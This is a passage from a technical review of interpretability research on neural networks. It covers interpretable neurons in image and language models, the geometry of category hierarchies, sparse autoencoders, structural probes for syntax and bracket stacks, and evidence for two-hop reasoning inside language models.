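Cammarata also trained new networks with later improvements to the architecture, such as residual connections, which work like a transformer's residual stream. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. With the improved architecture, but the same training data and about the same network size, the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose to between 99% and 100%. The new networks remained broadly understandable across a 300-fold range of sizes.

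Network size did change how specific the neurons were. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is a hierarchy of categories rather than parts. It also offers an alternative to superposition, because a network with too few neurons can make each one respond to a broader category instead of combining unrelated things.

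In the most direct test, researchers cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the 10 should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. According to 雷峰网, all 10 were interpretable. One detected curves and loops in general, replacing ten earlier detectors that each covered a separate orientation.

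This result is less decisive than it looks because theories of superposition predict that features share neurons most when they are rarely active, and curves and edges occur in nearly every photograph. A layer with only ten neurons might therefore keep a few broad features whether or not superposition occurs elsewhere. Cammarata also accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

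#### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing, then during training also comes to respond to a related thing, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an image network, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers and eventually to broccoli.

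Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron responded to a random mixture of things. But almost any two things are connected by some chain of resemblances, so finding a chain afterwards is weak evidence. Cammarata watched the neuron acquire its responses in order, which is much better evidence. The theory would be stronger if it could predict which response a neuron will acquire next.

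Even if there is a sensible explanation for how the neuron came to respond to both flowers and broccoli, the next layer receives only a single number from it and needs input from other neurons to distinguish the two.

### How much the new evidence changes

Other researchers disagree about how important the essay is. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook.

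*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known orientations, and they separated some neurons with several meanings into simpler features. Even if each neuron in a layer makes sense, the neurons alone do not seem to be a complete list of what the layer encodes.

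*Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* covers far more networks, applying an automatic score to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The score agrees well with human judgements of how easy a neuron is to interpret. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, which is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's view that better models are easier to understand. But the two approaches measure different things, since Cammarata also looks at a neuron's connections and at what suppresses it. A neuron may have a clear role even if the images that activate it most strongly look confusing.

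Nameable neurons may also be unusually easy to find in the last layer, because the network uses that layer to choose among 1,000 named categories. This can't be the whole explanation, since the last layer of the original InceptionV1 served the same purpose and was hard to interpret. Still, the 99% figure is for this network's last layer and may not hold for its middle layers.

The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main function. In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested more directly what the network uses. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the specialised feed-forward blocks of a larger Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.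 They also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Even if only a small share of a network's neurons activate strongly, that can still be many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Describing each neuron is therefore far from enough to follow the whole computation.

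What a neuron responds to can also differ from what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. Although the neuron looks like a mixture from its inputs, it promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This supports Cammarata's view of neurons but does not rule out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects it there because the need for compression is greater.

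### Texture without arrangement

A network can contain shape detectors and still base its answers mostly on texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018) with images whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They counted only the answers that matched one or the other. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose it 22.1% of the time. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, chose the shape 31.2% of the time, even though it has carefully documented curve detectors.

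A classifier can do well with hardly any information about how the parts of an image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built one that examines small patches of a photograph, 33 pixels on a side, and adds up the evidence from each, so rearranging the patches would not change its answer. Its top five guesses still included the correct category 87.6% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network puts parts together into wholes.

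This limits what we can infer from one circuit about the network's overall behaviour, but it doesn't refute the car circuit, whose weights plainly distinguish the top from the bottom. Olah and colleagues noted that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely correlates with the object. We can tell the two apart using images in which object and texture conflict, but often not using ordinary photographs.

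Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that probes could still recover shape from the hidden layers of networks that classified by texture, although shape had little influence on the answer when the two conflicted. Training can change this balance. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture unreliable, it classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

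### Correct pictures from disordered networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that produce the same picture but were developed in different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where, over many generations, visitors selected images they liked and the site produced mutated versions of them. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks of the same design to reproduce the final images.

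The two networks drew one of the images, a skull, almost identically, but their internal representations were very different. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make an eye wink without disturbing the rest of the skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways unrelated to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network compute what a single piece could, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs others.

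Both networks use their internal activations, so ablating neurons in either one would damage its picture, but the trained network has no units that correspond to the parts. An ablation that damages the output therefore doesn't show that a network is organised into parts, unless the damage is as specific as it was for trees and ski resorts.

The experiment is limited because a network that learns a single picture gains nothing from a reusable representation of a mouth or eye, whereas a classifier trained on thousands of different cars can reuse its representation of a wheel. The experiment proves that gradient descent can train a network to produce a correct output from a disordered representation, but not that this usually happens in large networks.

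InceptionV1 seems to be somewhere in between. Olah and colleagues found that it detects dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other for several layers before later neurons combine them. Each pathway assembles a head from recognisable parts, but the network has learned the same procedure twice. Its ten curve detectors likewise repeat one design, because a convolutional network reuses its weights when a pattern moves but not when it is rotated or reflected.

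## Categories and subcategories in language models

The car detector in InceptionV1 combines parts into a whole. In a taxonomy, each category instead contains the categories below it. Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, but most animals aren't dogs.

A language model could store facts about categories as an unconnected list. It could instead represent the taxonomy geometrically, so that relations between directions in its activations match the relations between categories. Someone could then tell from the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" that mammals and birds are both kinds of animal.

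### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between mammals and birds

In its last step, a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's fixed output vector. The difference between two tokens' scores determines their relative odds. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked which vector could represent "animal" and nothing else. Adding this vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal words and bird words.

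Suppose the output vectors are (1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1) for "eagle" and (0, 0) for "oak". Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the scores of "dog" and "eagle" by 1 each and leaves "oak" alone, as required. Adding (1, 0.5) would raise "dog" by 1.5 and "eagle" by only 0.5, so that vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". If "animal" is (1, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1) and "bird" is (1, −1), then

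$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = (1,0)\cdot(0,1) = 0$$

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}) = (1,0)\cdot(0,-2) = 0$$

Park and colleagues prove that these two relations hold for any parent category and its children, provided that suitable vectors exist. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. Because angles depend on the choice of coordinates, the researchers first rescale the output vectors to spread equally in every direction. This doesn't affect the model's predictions if the activations change to match.

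They tested this on Google's Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested categories. As predicted, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the log odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06.

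The individual changes behind that second average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a single mammal and reptile often changed by a factor of about three in either direction. The size of each change depends only on the output vectors, not on the input text. The experiment therefore shows how the last step would respond to a shift along this direction, but not whether the earlier layers ever produce one.

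### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that the same geometry appears for nonsense categories, and even for random, untrained output vectors. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, $a$ to $f$, whose output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Call $a$, $b$ and $c$ "bleggs", and call $a$ a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three tokens, and

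$$\frac{a+b+c}{3}\cdot\left(a-\frac{a+b+c}{3}\right)=\frac13-\frac13=0$$

The relation holds even though the categories are meaningless, because one set of tokens is a subset of the other. According to the post, it should still hold approximately in a real model, which has more tokens than dimensions.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added several. When they used a random category as the parent, the cosine was far from 0. This is expected, because if a and b are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between a and b − a is −0.71. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But when they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, which removes the meaning but keeps the nested sets, the cosine was still near 0.

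In the decisive test, each category was estimated from its own random 70% of words, so a child category's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors and moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This difference shows that meaning contributes to the geometry, probably because words in the same category have similar output vectors. The effect is much smaller than the first version of the experiment suggested.

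*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern throughout a model's layers. Parent and child vectors had an average cosine of 0.72, a child's difference from its parent was roughly perpendicular to the parent, and the differences of two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. However, if a parent's vector is close to the average of its children's, the differences roughly cancel out, and the last two results would follow, on average, for any set of concepts.

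### Closeness and inclusion

Similar output vectors could come simply from which words appear together in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that the tendency of two words to appear near each other falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. They proved that this pattern is enough to produce a hierarchy in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it.

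Four words are enough to see why. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart in the tree, through "animal", and so are "flower" and "tree", through "plant". Either animal is four steps from either plant. If $f(d)$ is the strength of co-occurrence at distance $d$, the amount of variation along each contrast is

$$\text{animals against plants: } f(0)+f(2)-2f(4) \qquad \text{bird against fish: } f(0)-f(2)$$

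The first is larger by $2(f(2)-f(4))$, which is positive whenever co-occurrence falls with distance. The most prominent direction that distinguishes any of the four words therefore separates animals from plants, and less prominent ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. All four words have the same value along an even more prominent direction. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. Vectors built only from their co-occurrence formula also reproduced most of the perpendicularity that Park and colleagues had found, so this geometry can arise without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

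Co-occurrence is also symmetric, since "animal" appears near "dog" exactly as often as "dog" appears near "animal". Closeness therefore can't show which category contains the other, as a taxonomy must.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this in mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For instance, every metric space is a topological space, but not vice versa. The vector for each concept was the average activation at the last token of texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. In two reasoning models from DeepSeek, these vectors reflected how close two concepts were but not which included the other, and simple word statistics captured the closeness at least as well. The vectors did not show the perpendicularity that Park and colleagues found.

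The models nevertheless contained the missing information. A probe on their activations could classify objects by whether they were instances of a structure, while the same probe on word statistics failed. Gangloff also captured the information with a different kind of concept vector, made by asking the model about objects, averaging the activations at the token that names each object, and subtracting the average for objects that are not instances of the structure. The limitation therefore comes from how the usual vectors are built, so failing to find a hierarchy in them is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

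### Mapping a child to its parent

Park and colleagues' method covers only the model's last step and only single-token words, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth". Sakata and colleagues developed a method for the inner layers, Linear Hierarchical Encoding:

1. Prompt the model for the parent of an item such as Tokyo. Save the activation $s$ at the item's last token in an earlier layer, and the average activation $o$ over the parent's tokens ("Japan") in a later layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21.
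2. Approximate the computation between them with a linear map, $o \approx Ws + b$. The matrix $W$ records how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight examples.
3. Run the map backwards to turn each parent's activation into a direction $v$ among the children's activations. This uses an approximate inverse of $W$ that keeps only its strongest dimensions, 160 out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.

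To read an item's parent, they choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the item's activation. To change it, they edit the activation $h$ at the item's last token in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Accuracy is the share of parents identified correctly. Causality is the share of edits after which the model gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

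They tested four models on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for fitting, and Asia and Africa for testing, so a map couldn't succeed by memorising countries. These are the averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Accuracy | Causality |
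|---|---|---|
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average activation of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding, parent labels shuffled | 0.007 | – |
| Random directions of the same size | – | 0.0014 |

The shuffled labels always came from the same level of the same hierarchy, so the low score with them shows that the method recovers particular parents and doesn't merely tell specific items from general ones. The random directions show that the answer doesn't change just because of the size of the push.

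Causality is a lenient measure, because the new parent only has to score higher than the old one. In a separate set of edits, Sakata and colleagues ranked all the answer choices, and the intended parent came first in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. As a side effect, the edits made 21% of answers wrong when applied to items from a third category that the model had previously answered correctly.

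A single map fitted on all five domains read parents almost as well, with an accuracy of 0.66, but its causality was only 0.36. Maps fitted on one domain could often read parents in another but rarely change them. The models therefore don't seem to have one general direction for "belongs to" that controls their answers in every domain.

### Readable categories that are hard to change

In the earlier figures for organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy is 0.80 but causality is only 0.12. Someone who used these directions to correct the model's mistakes would usually fail.

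Part of the gap depends on the prompt format. The main prompt was multiple choice and listed the possible parents. When the researchers used incomplete sentences instead, such as "dolphin is a", causality for organisms in Qwen3 8B rose from 0.41 to 0.63. In Qwen3 14B, even the crude method of averaging the children's activations improved from 0.15 to 0.54. Changing the category can therefore change the model's answers, and the 12% partly reflects the multiple-choice format.

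The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, causality was 0.40 for edits to layers 1 to 10 alone, 0.04 for layers 12 to 21, and 0.002 for layers 21 to 30. The parent is easy to read from the item's activation at layer 12, but changing it from that layer on has almost no effect. Attention has probably already copied the information to the position where the model gives its answer, in which case the researchers are reading a copy that the model no longer needs.

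### Changing a parent and checking the higher levels

If a model believed that Tokyo was in France, it should also place Tokyo in Western Europe. If it believed that Tokyo was in China, it should still place it in Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked about each level separately. These are the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B, with Tokyo as the example:

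| Edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | 42% changed | 85% stayed | 85% stayed |
| Japan to Turkey | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% stayed |
| Japan to France | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

The higher levels changed mostly when they should have, although nobody had edited them. The rates for answers that should stay the same are weaker evidence that the edits worked, since an edit with no effect would also leave those answers unchanged. Averaging the children's activations gave the best rates for these answers, 86% to 87%, but the worst rates for answers that should change.

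In the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country. The likely explanation is that the direction for France already contains a component for Europe, much as the vector for "mammal" contains the vector for "animal", so the edit would change the continent directly. If the model instead derived the continent from the new country, the country should change at least as often as the continent. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change passes up the hierarchy one level at a time.

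Across all five domains, 35% of the required changes succeeded in this model. In 83% of the failures, the model still ranked the original answer first after the edit, so the edits usually failed because they had too little effect.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Sakata and colleagues had to supply the hierarchy in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a long list of learned features, might find a hierarchy without being given one, but their training often breaks up general categories. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which an autoencoder learns separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Splitting gets worse as the list of features gets longer.

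In feature absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover. A feature for female names might be active for "Mary" and "Jane" but not for "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one feature occurs only with a more general one.

For example, let $g$ be the direction for female names and $l$ the direction for what is specific to "Lily", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "Lily" is $g + l$. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction reconstructs it using two strengths of 1, which add up to 2. It could instead use a single Lily feature pointing along $(g+l)/\sqrt{2}$, with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and leave the general feature inactive. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but training penalises the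 total strength, so it favours the second, in which the Lily feature has absorbed the general one.

The model's activations for "Lily" and "Mary" both contain $g$, but someone who looked only at the autoencoder's features could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name. This mistake is easy to make with the geometry that Park and colleagues describe, because each child's vector already contains its parent's.

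### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several autoencoders at once, each containing all the features of the next smaller one. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which applies the method to a model that reads medical images, gives the loss. Without an auxiliary term, it is

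$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \big\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and the sum runs over the nested sizes. Suppose the smallest size has room for the female-name feature but not for the Lily feature. If the general feature is silent on "Lily", the squared error at that size is 2. If it is active with a strength of 1, the error is 1. Absorption now has a cost, so the general feature has a reason to stay active.

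According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka sparse autoencoders tend to be the best or nearly the best at isolating a concept in a few features and at removing a chosen concept. Their performance also holds up as the number of features grows, but they don't reliably find the same features each time they are trained.

Other designs build in the hierarchy more directly. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each general feature has its own small autoencoder for more specific features, and this autoencoder runs only when the general feature is active. "Corgi" is then represented as "dog" plus a difference, as in Park and colleagues' geometry. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar design, in which only the few strongest features at each level can be active.

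Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared several sparse autoencoder designs on images. Their requirements for a hierarchy include that a parent be more general than its children, that siblings resemble each other, and that a parent be active whenever one of its children is, so an image that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis". The learned features were a reasonable basis for a hierarchy, but absorption damaged the results. Absorption also took a softer form, in which the parent stayed active but weakened as the child grew stronger. Checking only whether the parent is active would miss this form.

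### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model or the tool

Some of the structure these autoencoders produce comes from their design. If a corgi feature can't be active unless the dog feature is, the fact that "corgi" never appears without "dog" is not evidence about the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether autoencoders find consistent features, notes that the Matryoshka training objective encourages general features to come first. In standard autoencoders, absorption can instead hide a general category that the model does have.

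The design doesn't determine which specific features fall under which general ones, so if "corgi" falls under "dog" rather than "furniture", the reason must lie in the activations. But the grouping may reflect only which words occur together, as in Nava and Wyart's account.

Some checks could help show whether a hierarchy comes from the language model or from the autoencoder. If it comes from the model, it should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, a test on which Matryoshka autoencoders are still weak. It should also make much less sense when the autoencoder is trained on a network with random weights. If the model uses the hierarchy, strengthening the "dog" feature should make the model more likely to mention dogs without favouring corgis over poodles.

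Sakata and colleagues' edits are better evidence of a hierarchy in the model than the arrangement of an autoencoder's features is. The researchers supplied the links between items and their direct parents, but they derived the directions for places only from the lowest-level links, such as those between cities and their countries. When an edit that moved Tokyo from Japan to France also moved it to Europe, the link between France and Europe had to come from the model.

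## Tree structure and intermediate steps in reasoning

A language model has to work out the structure of each sentence it reads, whereas it can learn a fixed fact, such as that Tokyo is in Japan, once and reuse it. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but "was out of food" describes the chef.

Many questions also require the model to work something out as it answers. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a person would normally think of Texas first, although neither the question nor the answer mentions it. A model could build a tree of the sentence's structure, or identify Texas as an intermediate step, but it could also use cruder methods that usually give the same answer.

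### Sentence trees as distances

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which lines connect each word to the words that depend on it. The distance between two words is the number of lines on the path between them. In the example, "chef" and "was" are 1 apart, while "store" and "was" are 4 apart even though they are neighbours in the text. Anyone who knows all the distances can rebuild the tree by connecting the words that are 1 apart.

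Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the activations of language models. Their structural probe learns a matrix $B$ that picks out some directions in the activations and ignores the rest. It then measures the squared distance between the activations of two words, $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

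Gradient descent adjusts $B$, which is the same for every sentence, to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the distances in trees that people have drawn. A second probe does the same for depth, matching the squared length of $Bh_i$ to the number of lines between a word and the top of the tree.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. Squared distances can also match the distances in any tree exactly, if each edge of the tree has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. For example, suppose a word has three dependents, each 1 away from the word and 2 away from the other dependents. If the word is at (0, 0, 0) and its dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all the squared distances are right. Ordinary distances can't match this tree, because each dependent would have to be on the opposite side of the word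 from both of the others.

The probe did much better on trained models than on the alternatives. ELMo is a language model from 2018 that predates BERT.

| What the tree comes from | Lines placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Connecting each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after a layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
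| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The most useful comparison is the random layer, which reaches 59.8% without having learned any grammar, so training adds only 17 to 23 points. Hewitt and Manning also found no further improvement beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, so the trees take up a small part of the activations.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) later tested structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and found that they were weakest where sentences were most nested. For words ten levels deep in a tree, the probes did only about as well as a method that used the raw activations. The probes also tended to connect words that were close together in the sentence. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 points. How predictable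 the words were made little difference to accuracy, which is some evidence that the probes track grammar rather than familiar phrases.

These failures could come from the models or from the probes. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion post to the original paper, points out that a structural probe finds a tree only if the model encodes it in a form the probe can extract. Like other probes, a structural probe also does not show whether the model uses the tree.

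### Ablating a tree

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended structural probes to reasoning and added ablations. The main task gives a model a drawing of a small tree with up to seven numbered nodes and asks for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. The numbers are random, so the model can't predict which node is at the top. The best model tested, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that reasons in writing before it answers, got 88.5% of the paths exactly right.

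They collected the activations at each node in the model's final answer and kept only the ten directions along which these varied most. Within those directions, they fitted a distance probe, which used five dimensions in which the distances between nodes matched the distances in the tree, and a depth probe, which used one direction. The distance probe was fitted on trees with one or two levels below the top and still worked well on trees with three or four. The depth probe carried over only weakly to the deeper trees, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3.

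They then removed all six dimensions at layer 31 and had the model answer again. Accuracy dropped about as much as when they removed the six directions that varied most across the model's written reasoning. Removing the six directions that varied most across the node activations lowered accuracy slightly more.

They describe these as demanding baselines, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the tree structure. The probe's six dimensions lie within the ten that varied most across the nodes, so removing them also removes much of the other information that distinguishes the nodes, such as their numbers. A better control would be to remove six random dimensions from the same ten.

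#### Mathematical problems and other tests

Dawes and colleagues also tried the probes on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. These problems don't come with a tree, so they used another language model to label which earlier steps each step of a solution depended on. They fitted the probes to the resulting graph and measured how many of the model's originally correct answers became wrong after each ablation.

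| Subspace removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same size | 2.75 points | 6.23 points |
| Depth | 3.02 points | 18.36 points |
| Distance | 5.49 points | 33.77 points |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 points | 39.02 points |

The reasoning model originally solved 91% of 400 problems, so 5.49 points is about 20 problems and 2.75 points is about 10. Removing depth and distance together also did less damage than removing distance alone, which suggests chance plays a large part in these differences. The effect in the chat model is much too large to be mainly due to chance. Dawes and colleagues attribute it to the chat model being more fragile, rather than representing hierarchy more strongly.

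Results were mixed on HiBench, a set of tests of hierarchical reasoning. On a task that asks for the common ancestor of two nodes, the reasoning model got 33 of 82 questions right. After the researchers removed the probe's subspace, the model still got 17 of those 33 right, compared with 24 after a random ablation. But it also corrected 16 of its 49 wrong answers, so the total was still 33. The subspace clearly affects the answers, but removing it should have lowered the total if it held a tree that the model needed.

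### Brackets and stacks

Strings of brackets are a simpler test because their structure is unambiguous. In "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A computer program would normally track the open brackets with a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes the newest one when that bracket closes. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack.

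Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), three of the H-Probes researchers, found that small transformers can solve this task without depending much on the directions that encode depth. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, they trained models with two layers and one attention head on strings with 20 or more types of bracket. Probes could read both depth and tree distance from the activations, but ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and ablating a few distance dimensions had almost no effect.

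The models did depend on attention. At each closing bracket, the second layer's attention went almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 1.4. The result was similar in a model that made verbs agree with their subjects, where blocking the connection from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

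When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the values the attention head uses to find the right bracket, they found that the depth and distance directions are involved, so it would be too strong to conclude that these models ignore depth. The hierarchy seems to matter mainly for determining where the head attends. Both tasks also depend on finding a single earlier token, which favours this kind of solution.

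*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reports the opposite result for a simpler task. In this task, different types of bracket can overlap freely, as in "([)]", so a separate count for each type is enough. Singh trained a one-layer transformer to predict which brackets could come next, then removed the main direction that a probe used to read one type's count. With six types of bracket, the share of strings that the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

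The collapse is less dramatic than it looks, because one mistake makes the whole string wrong. A model that got each position right 90% of the time, independently, would get only about 4% of 30-token strings right. A bigger limitation is that Singh removed the direction only from the final activations, just before the output. An opening bracket can always come next, and a closing bracket can come next if one of its type is open. The final activations must therefore encode whether each count is above zero, and the ablation may have destroyed only that information. The result doesn't show that the model uses a full count to update its state from one bracket to the next.

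A full stack also has to record which type of bracket is in each position. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tests this with a stack of six slots, each with four possible types, which takes 24 dimensions to encode. Removing those dimensions from eight early components at once reduced the model's score on new strings to 0.37, while removing them from any one of three feed-forward blocks alone left it between 0.77 and 0.85. Ablating only one place would therefore have understated the stack's importance.

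### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Questions that combine two facts are called two-hop questions. The best-known attempt to see both hops inside a model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

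To trace the intermediate steps, researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. They then identified which active features increased the activation of others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". Another path led from Dallas to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

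The replacement model is only an approximation, so they tested the explanation on Claude itself:

- **Suppressing Dallas** weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals.
- **Suppressing "capital"** weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- **Replacing Texas with California** made the model answer "Sacramento". The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

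The swap is good evidence of an intermediate step. "Sacramento" depends on both the new state and the request for a capital, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it. But the researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative multiples of their usual values, well outside the normal range. The experiment shows that changing the state is enough to change the answer, but not how much the original answer depended on the Texas step and how much on the shortcut.

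Lindsey and colleagues also selected this example from the prompts they tried, and they say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of them. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

### How often the second hop succeeds

A model may know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", so that the models couldn't have memorised the combined answer. The models learned the separate facts, and could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they first wrote down who the spouse was. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training included hundreds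 of worked examples with other people.

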